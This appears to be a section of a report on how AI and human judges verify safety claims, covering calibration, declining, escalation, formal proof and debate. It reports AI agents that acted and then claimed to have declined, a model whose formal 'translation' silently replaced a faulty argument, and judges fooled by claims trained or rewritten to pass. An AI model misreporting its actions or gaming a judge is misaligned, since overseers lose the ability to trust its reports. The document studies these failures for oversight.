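The Clopper–Pearson bound also gives the smallest calibration set that could support a given error rate. The best possible result is that the judge makes no errors in n judged cases. If its true error rate were R, the probability of that result would be (1 − R)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the error rate is below R, this probability must be no more than 5%, which means

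n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − R)

Showing that the error rate is below 1% therefore takes 299 judged cases without an error, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. With no errors, the number of cases needed is about 3 divided by the target error rate. A single error raises the requirement for 1% to 473 cases, and a second raises it to 628.

These figures count only the cases on which the judge gives a verdict. At 20% coverage, a judge would need about 1,500 known cases to give 299 verdicts, and about 15,000 to give 2,995. Coverage tends to fall as the acceptable error rate falls, so the number of known cases required grows faster than the rule of thumb predicts.

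In the pathogen example, the engineer should pass a claim only if the probability that it is false is below 3%. To show with 95% confidence that her passes meet this limit, she would need a record of 99 earlier passes on similar claims, all of them correct. Her correct fails would not count, because they don't show how often her passes are wrong. If a wrong pass were ten times as bad, the limit would drop to 0.3% and she would need 998 passes.

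No company has 99 comparable models for which it knows whether they help novices make a pathogen. Ninety-nine trials as large as the one by Hong and colleagues would need about 15,000 participants, and that trial did not settle the question even for the models it tested. This method can establish an AI judge's error rate on plentiful claims that someone can later check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests, but it cannot establish a low error rate for rare claims about catastrophic harm.

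### New kinds of claim

All of these calculations assume that future claims and the calibration cases are drawn at random from the same pool. Small departures from this assumption may not matter much. Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from another. It still met its target of 85% agreement in 91.0% of runs, although coverage was 55% instead of 63%. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches about three months later and got substantially different pages, but the old thresholds still kept the average error rate within the limit.

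Changing the form of the task can do more damage. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose the best of ten answers instead of the better of two. The single-threshold method should have met its target in 90% of runs, but did so in only about 48% to 79%, even when calibrated on cases with ten answers. They attribute this to the judge spreading its probability over more options, which makes its confidence harder to interpret. Having the judge draw up a shortlist and then choose from it brought the figure above 90%. Some of these researchers also worked on the tests by Jin and colleagues, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

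Badshah and colleagues say that any change to the task, the judge or the model under review calls for a new calibration. By that rule, an AI developer needs a new calibration for each new model it reviews. Cases from last year's models may still be useful, but the developer has to argue that they are similar enough to the new model's cases, and the formula doesn't help establish that.

### Claimants who adapt to the judge

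The guarantee also assumes that claimants do not adapt to the judge. Suppose the judge confidently passes 1 in 100 false claims in the calibration set. A safety team whose claim is false could rewrite its file after each refusal and resubmit it. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give the team a 63% chance of at least one pass. Real attempts would not be independent, and a team that learned from each refusal might need far fewer. Training a model to win the judge's approval could have a similar effect even if nobody intended to deceive, because training would reward whatever persuades the judge, whether or not it is true.

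This can happen even if the original calibration was correct, because the judge would face claims selected for their ability to pass, and the calibration set contained few of those. The company can limit resubmissions and count every attempt as part of the same claim. It can also have a separate team write false claims to fool the judge and add them to the calibration set. The resulting error rate would apply to attacks about as good as that team's, so a more capable claimant could still exceed it.

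### Human agreement and the truth

Jung and colleagues count a verdict as correct if it matches the choice of most human annotators. In one of their examples, the question was who Nikola Tesla was. One answer called him "a great electrical engineer". The other was longer and referred to him throughout as a woman. Every annotator and the judge preferred the longer answer, so the method counted the judge's verdict as correct. This standard is reasonable for a company that wants to know which answer customers will like. But if the claim is that an answer is accurate, the method may be certifying that the judge repeats people's mistakes.

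Human annotators also disagree with one another. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports an average agreement between them of 0.801 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the labels are this noisy, an error rate of 0.1% against them means little. The labels may be wrong more often than the judge is, and calibration will not reveal mistakes that the judge shares with the annotators.

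Factual questions reduce this problem but do not remove it. Badshah and colleagues had reference answers for all their questions, and in the main tests they used another language model to decide whether each answer meant the same as a reference. At an error limit of 15%, one judge's coverage on the Google questions fell from 56% to zero when they required an exact match instead, although the judge and the answers were the same. Exact matching had marked correct answers as wrong because they were phrased differently, so the judge appeared to make more errors than it did.

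### Claims without known answers

A company can calibrate a judge only on claims that somebody has managed to check. These are likely to be easier than the claims it most needs the judge for, so the error rate measured on them may be too low. Collecting more such claims would tighten the statistical bound without correcting this bias.

It could instead create cases with known answers, like the altered file that tests whether the engineer notices a flaw. Someone could also train a model to have a hidden weakness and write a report that denies it. A judge that fails on such cases is a bad one, but a pass is harder to interpret because a planted error may be cruder than one that a capable model makes by accident. Nobody can measure that difference without first finding the real errors.

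Some claims can also be checked later. A proof that nobody could check one year may have a machine-checked version the next, and the company can then compare the old verdict with the result. It should do the same for claims on which the judge declined, since otherwise it will never learn whether the threshold was too strict. The pathogen claim is unlikely to be settled so clearly. An attack that used the model would show that the claim was false, but years without an attack could mean only that nobody had tried.

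## How reliably people and AI judges decline when they should

A judge can keep its error rate below 10% and still decline hundreds of claims it had the evidence to settle, because the error rate covers only claims that received a verdict. Several experiments have therefore tested declining directly, by mixing cases that the available evidence settles with cases that it leaves open.

### Two ways to go wrong

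A supervisor can err by giving a premature verdict, one the evidence does not support, or by abstaining when the evidence is sufficient. Suppose two reviewers get the same 60 claims, and the files contain enough evidence to decide only 40. The first reviewer rules on all 60 and is right about those 40. The second declines the 20 undecidable claims and 20 of the decidable ones, and is right about the 20 she judges. Each has responded correctly to 40 of the 60 claims, or 67%. But the first would approve a dangerous model when the file doesn't show whether it is safe, while the second would send the virologist a lot of unnecessary work.

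To tell these reviewers apart, the company has to measure each failure separately:

Premature verdict rate = verdicts on undecidable claims ÷ undecidable claims

Needless abstention rate = abstentions on decidable claims ÷ decidable claims

The first reviewer's rates are 100% and 0%, and the second's are 0% and 50%. Coverage cannot replace these rates, because low coverage is appropriate if most of the claims are undecidable.

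Penalising wrong answers does not solve the problem either. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) re-scores eight models, mostly from 2024, on short factual questions, with one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for declining. GPT-4o drops from second place to sixth because it had guessed on nearly every question. But all eight models scored below zero, so a model that never answered would have ranked first.

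### AI judges with a third option

*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) put eight models in a position close to that of a supervisor with an incomplete file. It asked them whether a patient met a clinical criterion and let them answer "met", "not met" or "unable to determine". It used 16 scoring systems, in which a doctor adds up points for a patient's risk factors and compares the total with a threshold. One system estimates stroke risk in people with a type of irregular heartbeat. It gives 2 points for an earlier stroke and 1 each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

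A judge can sometimes reach a verdict even when information is missing. If the file records an earlier stroke, the patient is at high risk whatever the file omits. If it records high blood pressure, omits diabetes and rules out everything else, the total could be 1 or 2. The judge should work out the lowest and highest totals that the missing items allow. The criterion is met if the lowest total reaches the threshold, and not met if the highest falls short. Otherwise the judge should decline.

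Watanabe and colleagues tested each model only on scoring systems that it could explain correctly. With complete files, the models were nearly always right. The table gives the share of correct responses from four of them on incomplete files, first with a plain prompt and then with a cautious one, which asked for step-by-step reasoning and encouraged the model to decline when unsure:

| Model | Decidable, plain prompt | Decidable, cautious prompt | Undecidable, plain prompt | Undecidable, cautious prompt |
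|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 85% | 11% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 43% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 93% | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 62% | 64% | 86% |

GPT-5.2 with the plain prompt gave a premature verdict on 89% of the undecidable cases, so offering a third option is not enough. A physician examined 125 wrong answers from a prompt that asked for reasoning and found that in 102 of them the model had assumed a plausible value for the missing item. The engineer would make the same mistake if she assumed that an omitted control experiment had gone as expected.

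Watanabe and colleagues conclude that reducing premature verdicts inevitably increases needless abstentions, but "inevitably" seems too strong. Across all the models and prompts, those that did better on undecidable cases tended to do worse on decidable ones (correlation −0.45). However, while the cautious prompt made Llama 4 Maverick decline more of the decidable cases, the other three models in the table improved on the undecidable cases without declining more of the decidable ones. Each model faced at most 32 cases of each kind, so small differences mean little.

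The fact-checking study by Pavlíček and colleagues tested what judges do when the file is full but the decisive evidence is missing. Two judges read 300 claims with the relevant evidence, and then again with only passages written for other claims on related topics. Their counts give these rates for the two failures:

| Judge | Needless abstentions, evidence supplied | Premature verdicts, evidence withheld |
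|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 60 of 255 (24%) | 43 of 300 (14%) |
| 27 billion parameters | 113 of 255 (44%) | 21 of 300 (7%) |

The first column leaves out 45 claims for which "not enough information" was the right answer even with the evidence supplied. The larger judge gave half as many premature verdicts but abstained needlessly almost twice as often. Pavlíček and colleagues write that the models did not separate the two situations and "moved along one scale from deciding often to deciding rarely". They tested small open models with reasoning switched off, so a stronger judge might do better.

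The larger judge sometimes declined because it took its instructions literally. One claim said that two named men had been sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men, so the larger judge declined, while the smaller one accepted the claim. The larger judge's answer was defensible because the prompt required evidence for the whole claim. A company that sees many needless abstentions should check what it told its reviewers before concluding that they are too timid.

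Most of the premature verdicts were right, 27 of 43 from the smaller judge and 17 of 21 from the larger one. The judges may have remembered the claims or found hints in the other passages. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) warns that a judge without the evidence it needs falls back on its prior beliefs, and may then mark down a valid approach only because it is unfamiliar. A supervisor who reaches the right verdict in this way has not verified the claim. Scoring verdicts only by whether they were right would reward judging without the needed evidence, which is least reliable for new models that nobody yet knows much about.

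### Reasoning models and newer models

Larger experiments have tested models that answer questions instead of judging claims. Their results matter for supervision because an AI judge is usually the same kind of model with different instructions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, and more than 35,000 of the questions had no definite answer. In one example, a vet has prescribed a drug by body weight, and the owner asks how much to give the dog without saying what the dog weighs.

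Larger models were barely better at declining than smaller ones. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two models that had extra reasoning training with versions that didn't. The reasoning models answered more questions correctly, but their rate of proper abstention was 24% lower on average. They often invented the missing information. Some expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway, so a company that reads only an AI judge's verdict may miss a warning. Treating every expression of doubt as an abstention would produce too many abstentions, because the models also voiced doubt about questions they could answer.

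Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training is responsible, because it rewards correct answers to problems that always have one. Their models date from 2024 and early 2025, but *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT-5.4, which declined instructions for robots less often the more reasoning effort it used. In the medical test, however, asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the share of undecidable cases that all eight models declined. A company should therefore test its AI judge with the same prompt and reasoning setting it will use in practice.

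Some of the newest models decline very often, though not always on the right questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 194 multiple-choice questions written from research papers about the Arctic. Each question had one version that included the right answer and another that replaced it with a wrong one, and models could abstain on both. When the right answer was available, GPT-5.6 Sol abstained 0.2% of the time, three Claude models between 36% and 49%, and ChatGPT Astra 63%. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average across eight models, and the increase was statistically significant for only two, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

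Part of the explanation may be that a model that cannot identify the right answer also cannot detect its absence, but this does not account for Astra's results. Astra answered 37% of the time when the right answer was available, and its overall score implies that roughly nine in ten of those answers were right. When the right answer was removed, it still answered 26% of the time. It therefore seems to have chosen a wrong option on many questions that it could have answered correctly if the right option had been there. Automated checks, not people, confirmed that the wrong options were wrong, so a few may have been arguable.

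Astra had the highest overall accuracy of the eight models, at 54.1%, counting proper abstentions as correct. A model that always abstained would have scored 50%.

### Agents that should stop

An AI supervisor may also be able to act on its verdict, for example by releasing a file or approving a payment, and declining after it has acted may be too late. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools, decline when they should. It used 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task was straightforward and the other had a single change that should have made the agent refuse or ask for clarification. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook, seven models cancelled the flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

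An agent passed a pair only if it handled both versions correctly, so it could not score well by always acting or always declining. An agent that declined at random with probability q would pass a pair with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%.

The two best of the 17 models were almost tied. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 59.5% of the pairs and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%, but they made different mistakes:

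| Model | Straightforward tasks done | Other tasks properly declined | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 77.8% |

Neither the average nor the pass rate for pairs distinguishes the two models. A company that is more worried about a wrong pass than a delay would have reason to prefer Opus, but only the two middle columns show this. Some of the failures on straightforward tasks may reflect a lack of skill rather than excessive caution.

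When the agents should have declined, they did so properly 59.9% of the time and carried on 19.7% of the time. In another 17.8% of cases, they held back from the critical action but never said they were declining, so the user would not have known that the task needed attention. The worst outcome for anyone relying on the record occurred in the remaining 2.6%, when the agent took the action and then claimed to have declined.

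In 74% of the failures where the reason to stop emerged during the task, the agent had already seen that reason. Agents did worst when evidence conflicted, passing an average of 28% of pairs, compared with 67% when they lacked a necessary tool. The laboratory trial and computer-based study in the engineer's file also conflict. Success on the straightforward version of a task did not make an agent more likely to decline the version it should decline, so a good record of correct verdicts is weak evidence that an AI judge knows when to stop.

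### People who check an AI's answer

Two biases make it harder for people to decline. Automation bias leads them to assume that a machine's answer is right and to pay too little attention to signs that it is wrong. Confirmation bias, which is more general, leads them to favour information that supports what they already believe. A reviewer who starts out trusting the safety team's model may show both biases by giving too much weight to the parts of the file that agree with it.

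Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who judged a model's answers on subjects they did not know well. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right. In the first study, 192 people answered difficult questions with two possible answers. The model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, was right on 75% of them. Participants gave a probability for each answer before and after talking to the model. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers.

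Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but it gave no overall advantage. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions. A method that improved accuracy on those questions by 10 points and changed nothing else would raise overall accuracy by only 2.5 points. A participant who always agreed with the model would have scored 75%. The questions the model gets wrong matter most to a supervisor, so reading the case against a claim could be worthwhile even if overall accuracy barely changes.

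In the second study, participants read longer answers from the model and then researched them online. Some also had research guidance written by the same model. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. If the engineer asks for another week with the file, the extra reading could make her confident enough to pass a claim she should have declined.

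Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people working without it. They suggest that part of this success may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. That strategy can work well in a quiz, but a supervisor who used it would approve every claim she couldn't assess, when she should decline to judge those claims.

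People also defer to AI systems on questions where the system's confidence is low. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's suggestions on 122 such items adopted them 77% of the time when they were right and 61% of the time when they were wrong. A company that sends a judge's uncertain cases to a person should therefore consider hiding the judge's preferred answer. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had briefly used an AI system for literature reviews said they would accept its summaries without further checking, though this was only a stated intention. People who expected to save more time were more willing to skip the check.

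None of these results shows how often people decline when they should. Few experiments appear to have let human reviewers answer "I cannot tell" or ask for help, and recorded how often they did. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on people who make decisions with AI, lists measures such as accuracy, agreement with the AI and over-reliance, but no rate of declining. Studies of forensic examiners, who can report an inconclusive finding, are an exception.

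Researchers could recover some of this information from experiments that collected probabilities. With the costs in the pathogen example, they could count an answer as an abstention if it put the probability that the claim is false between 0.03 and 0.70. But a participant who privately gives a probability of 0.2 might still sign the approval when an executive is waiting for it. The AI results do not show how people act under that pressure, because an AI judge does not have to tell its manager that it has no answer.

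### Testing an organisation's own reviewers

An organisation can measure both failures by mixing test files into its reviewers' ordinary work. The paired designs used for AI models are a good template. Somebody outside the review team takes an old file that contains enough evidence to settle a claim, and makes a second version without the decisive evidence. Adding other material that looks relevant, as Pavlíček and colleagues did, keeps the second file from looking suspiciously thin.

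Removing evidence from a case file does not always make a claim undecidable. To check, the person preparing the file can write two possible results for the missing experiment, one that would make the claim true and one that would make it false. If both fit the remaining evidence, the reviewer should decline to give a verdict. If only one fits, the claim is still decidable. Test cases can also come from real investigations. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) takes its "cannot determine" labels from published investigation reports, although a different investigator might have reached a conclusion from the same evidence.

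Each human reviewer should see only one version of a pair, because a comparison would reveal what was missing. The organisation should also avoid announcing how many files are undecidable. Reviewers who know that a third of them are may start declining about a third. It can then score the responses like this:

| Test file | Pass | Fail | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound claim | Correct | Wrong verdict | Needless abstention |
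| Flawed claim | Wrong verdict | Correct | Needless abstention |
| Undecidable claim | Premature pass | Premature fail | Correct |

An evaluation should count premature passes separately when passing a dangerous model would do the most harm. Reviewers who decline should also say what evidence is missing, since a correct decision made for the wrong reason may have been luck. Some claims need a separate score for each part. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tests models on questions where they should answer some parts and abstain on others, and a safety claim that covers several kinds of pathogen could have the same structure. For AI judges, the log should show whether the judge declined or a validation rule overrode its verdict, a distinction drawn in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026).

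A small test can expose a bad reviewer, but confirming that a reviewer is good takes many more files. If a reviewer correctly declines all 20 undecidable files, her true rate of premature verdicts could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 5%, she would have to decline 59 such files without a mistake. An AI judge can review that many in an afternoon, but a human reviewer who needs a week for each file would take more than a year. The organisation can use shorter files or pool the results of several reviewers, although a pooled rate may hide one person who passes everything.

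A reviewer who gives too many premature verdicts may respond to a general warning by abstaining more often on every kind of claim. It is probably better to ask her to list the missing evidence before she gives a verdict and say whether any of it could change her answer. This addresses the habit of filling gaps with plausible assumptions, which caused most of the models' mistakes in the medical test. A second round with new files would show whether she gives fewer premature verdicts without a matching rise in needless abstentions.

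## Escalating to an expert, a stronger check or deeper access

When the engineer rightly declines to judge the pathogen claim, someone else has to assess it. Where the claim should go depends on why she could not verify it, so the most senior expert available is not always the right choice.

### Matching the route to the cause

| What is missing | Where the claim goes | What should come back |
|---|---|---|
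| A clear meaning | The claimant | New wording, and a result that would count as a fail |
| Evidence | The claimant, or an outside tester | Results of a test that the reviewer specified in advance |
| Access | Someone with authority to grant it | The logs, model version or unfiltered system she asked for |
| Expertise | A specialist | A verdict, or a statement of what evidence would allow one |
| Any expert who can check the whole claim | A method that breaks it into checkable parts | A result for each part, and a reason to think that the parts add up to the claim |

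When evidence is missing, whoever made the claim usually has to produce it, and may choose a test that the model is likely to pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors define their own metrics and criteria instead of validating the ones a company has picked. The engineer can do the same on a small scale by deciding on the test, the number of participants and what result counts as a failure before the safety team begins.

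A supervisor should send a request for access to whoever can grant it, which may not be the safety team. The request should name the item needed and the question it would answer. For example, a supervisor might request the unfiltered model to find out whether refusals come from ignorance or from a filter. If the company denies the request, the supervisor should record the denial because it limits what any later verdict can mean.

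Supervisors often lack more than one thing they need to verify a claim. The engineer lacks expertise, and the laboratory trial in her file is also inconclusive. If she sends the virologist everything, he may spend a week on it only to report that the trial was too small. It would be quicker to ask him first to spend an hour identifying what evidence would settle the claim. She would then know whether to send the file to him or back to the safety team.

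An AI judge could do some of this sorting if it recorded why it stopped. In *AI-Instigated Human Oversight*, Roy (2026) proposes a medical AI system that calls in a person when it detects a problem. It has four layers of self-assessment, including one for uncertainty in its prediction and another for the context of the case. The separate layers would help show which kind of person to call. But Roy presents only the design and its mathematics, with no clinical test, and AI judges have often failed to notice what they lack.

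### What the escalation file should contain

The next reviewer should be able to start work without asking the engineer what she meant. The file needs:

- The exact claim, with the model version and settings it covers. Brundage and colleagues warn of "configuration drift", in which a new tool, a looser filter or a different system prompt makes an old finding misleading although the model itself has not changed.
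- The decision that depends on the claim, the deadline, and the loss from each kind of wrong verdict.
- All the evidence the engineer saw, who produced it, and what she requested but did not receive.
- The checks she carried out, including those that found nothing.
- The question she could not answer. "Please review" invites the virologist to start again from page one. "Did novices fail at DNA assembly for lack of skill, or because the model advised them badly?" tells him where to look.
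- Every earlier submission of the claim and every reviewer who has seen it. Otherwise the safety team could try one expert after another until somebody passed it.
- The engineer's own opinion, in a separate document that the virologist opens later.

### Judging before seeing the earlier opinion

Although the engineer has declined to give a verdict, her notes may show that she thinks the claim is probably true. Suppose the virologist, working alone, would wrongly pass 10% of false claims. If he goes along with notes that favour a pass half the time, and otherwise judges as he would alone, he will wrongly pass 55% of the false claims that come with such notes. These numbers are invented, but the effect is plausible given how often people in the experiment on human-AI complementarity adopted an AI system's wrong suggestions, though a colleague's opinion may be more or less persuasive than a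 machine's.

Permanently hiding the engineer's notes from the virologist would waste whatever she noticed. He should record a provisional verdict and a probability before reading her opinion, then revise his answer if he wants to. The company keeps both versions. If he keeps moving towards her view without citing a new fact, his second opinion adds little.

The expert should have the facts from the beginning, so the main file should include that the laboratory changed its protocol in week three. Opinions such as "the trial looks sound" can wait.

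Even in a blind review, the two reviewers are less independent than they appear, because both rely on the same file. If the safety team left out an unfavourable result, the virologist will miss it just as the engineer did. He can correct her reasoning, but he needs access to the original records or a new test to find an omission.

### Who should not review

The next reviewer should not have built the model, written the claim or run the tests behind it. The reviewer also should not gain from the model's release or report to the executive who is waiting for the answer. For outside auditors, Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms.

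Strict conflict-of-interest rules may exclude nearly everyone who understands the subject. Few people know both virology and frontier AI, for example, and many of them may have worked for the companies concerned. A workable compromise is to let an expert with a conflict explain the evidence and answer questions, provided the conflict is recorded in the file, while someone without a stake gives the verdict. The independent reviewer will know less, so this arrangement suits claims that a non-specialist can judge once an expert has explained them.

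An AI judge can also have something like a conflict of interest. If it comes from the same family as the model under review, similar training may have led both to make the same mistakes, in which case the judge will tend to accept those mistakes when it reviews the model's work.

### Expert capacity and time limits

Suppose a company receives 500 claims a week and its reviewers escalate 20% of them. The experts then receive 100 cases a week but can finish only 90. The backlog grows by 10 a week, and after half a year 260 claims are waiting, which is nearly three weeks' work. Reordering the queue would change which claims wait, but the backlog would keep growing.

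Cutting the number of escalations to just below 90 would stop the growth but leave long delays. Cases arrive unevenly, some take far longer than others, and experts cannot save the idle hours of a quiet week for a busy one. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, cases arrive at random and a single team handles them in order, taking a randomly varying time over each. The average time from arrival to completion, in weeks, is

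Average time = 1 ÷ (weekly capacity − weekly arrivals)

| Escalations a week | Share of 500 claims | Average time to completion | Cases that take more than a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 16% | 0.1 weeks | Under 0.01% |
| 85 | 17% | 0.2 weeks | 0.7% |
| 88 | 17.6% | 0.5 weeks | 14% |
| 89 | 17.8% | 1 week | 37% |

When the workload rises by a tenth, from 80 cases to 88, the average time becomes five times as long. Real reviews would take longer than these figures suggest, because several experts work side by side and each may need days for one file. The average time would still rise steeply near full capacity, so a company that wants its experts fully occupied must accept long and unpredictable delays.

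A time limit has to allow for queueing delays. A one-week limit is realistic at 80 escalations a week, but at 88, queueing alone would make about one case in seven miss it. When the limit expires, the claim should return to the decision-maker as unresolved, never as a pass. The company should also check whether experts under pressure are approving everything, since that is the quickest way to clear a backlog. Mixing undecidable test files into the queue would reveal this.

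### Choosing which claims the experts see

If the experts can take only 80 of the 100 cases, someone must choose which 80. Machine-learning researchers study this choice as "learning to defer". A system learns from past cases for which its own answer, an expert's answer and the truth are all known. It then passes on the cases in which the expert is likely to do better. It may keep some of the cases it is least sure about, because they would baffle the expert as well. To stay within the limit, the system can rank the cases by how much it expects the expert to improve on its answer, and refer the top 80. It can also apply a penalty to each referral and raise the penalty until it refers no more than 80.

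In the pathogen example, the ranking can depart from intuition. The virologist reduces the expected loss from that of the engineer's best verdict without him to 1, which allows for his own possible mistakes. If the claim has a 50% probability of being false, she would fail it at an expected loss of 5, so consulting him saves 4. At 9%, she would pass it at an expected loss of 9, so consulting him saves 8. The claim she considers 91% likely to be true should therefore go to him ahead of the one she finds evenly balanced, because she would pass it, and a mistake could release a dangerous model.

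Suppose cases with an improvement above 4 fill all the places. The engineer should then escalate only when the probability of falsehood is between 0.05 and 0.50, rather than between 0.03 and 0.70. This is the best use of a fixed number of experts, but she then passes a claim with a 4% chance of being false because the queue is full. One more place would reduce the loss by about 4 for a fee of 2, so the company should buy more of the virologist's time before it accepts that risk.

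Learning to defer needs many past cases with known answers. These are as scarce for claims about catastrophic harm as they were for calibration. The expert's record may also mislead if it dates from when he had time to read each file properly. For rare and serious claims, a company may do better to reserve some expert hours in advance than to rely on a learned ranking.

### Machine-checked proof

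Some claims are too hard for any available expert to verify, or would take experts years to verify. A stronger check can help if it gives the supervisor something smaller to verify than the whole argument.

Mathematics has the clearest example of a stronger check. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. If Lean accepts the proof without added axioms and without the keyword "sorry", which marks a gap, the formal theorem follows from Lean's axioms. The supervisor can then skip the proof and confirm only that the formal theorem and its definitions mean what the claim means, which may require reading a few pages instead of hundreds.

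On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. They cover 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation. OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors.

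OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three of them within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others. When claims build on one another like this, reviewers should start with the results that support the most others.

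Expert reading alone would be slow at this scale. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked through thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. The same article quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable but worries about those without a Lean check.

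An earlier test gives some reason for that worry. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten problems in First Proof, a set of unpublished research problems, but only two of the proofs survived expert review. Those systems dated from early 2026 and newer models are much stronger, so the failure rate is out of date, but a non-expert can still learn very little from a confident manuscript. By August, OpenAI could release ten proofs with complete Lean certificates, according to Quartz (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell thought that in October, too, it should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have let experts focus on the proofs that no computer had checked.

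### When the formal proof and the written proof differ

A Lean certificate can be valid while the written argument beside it is wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true, but the proof they supplied relied on an incorrect factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. The model returned a Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted it. A supervisor who saw only that the "translation" had passed would conclude that the faulty argument was sound.

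Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. One lemma in the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it establishes something weaker. For another estimate, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows that the main theorem is correct. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

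How much this matters depends on the claim. The Lean proof is enough to show that the theorem is true, provided someone has checked the formal statement. To establish that the paper is correct, the supervisor also needs to compare it with the code or have specialists read it in the ordinary way. A mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative lemma in later work cannot cite the Lean proof for it.

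Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful automatic translation into formal language is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of predicting whether any given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve. This result limits machines that must handle every possible text. It does not prevent a specialist from comparing one theorem with its formal version, which is what a reviewer needs.

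Formal proof cannot establish most safety claims. No set of axioms implies, for example, that a model gives novices no useful help with pathogens. Software is an intermediate case. A formal proof can show that a program meets its specification, but it offers no protection against an attack that the specification omits.

### Replication

Replication can test claims about how someone obtained a result. OpenAI said nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one AI agent. A Lean proof cannot confirm this, because the proof would be just as valid if a team had guided the model for a month. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland recommends treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work. An advisory panel of mathematicians had asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing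 power behind their results, as Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports, but OpenAI did not publish the prompts.

An escalation file that lists an expert should state what that expert agreed to check, because readers may otherwise assume the expert verified the claim. OpenAI had consulted the panel about how to publish. Engadget said the panel had confirmed the breakthroughs, while International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the panel had not endorsed them.

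In a safety review, an outside team can rerun the company's own evaluations. If the results match, a supervisor who does not understand the tests can conclude that the company probably ran them as described, but not that the tests were good, since a flawed test will often give the same wrong answer twice. Rerunning only some of the evaluations can also miss misreported results. If a company misreported five of its 50 evaluations, an auditor who repeats ten chosen at random has a 31% chance of picking none of the five.

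### Debate between AI systems

A supervisor who cannot find the flaw in an argument may still recognise it when someone points it out, and debate relies on this. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose an answer and argue for it. A second copy of the model, the critic, stated whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the same judges also evaluated the proposer's argument without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers that a computer could check.

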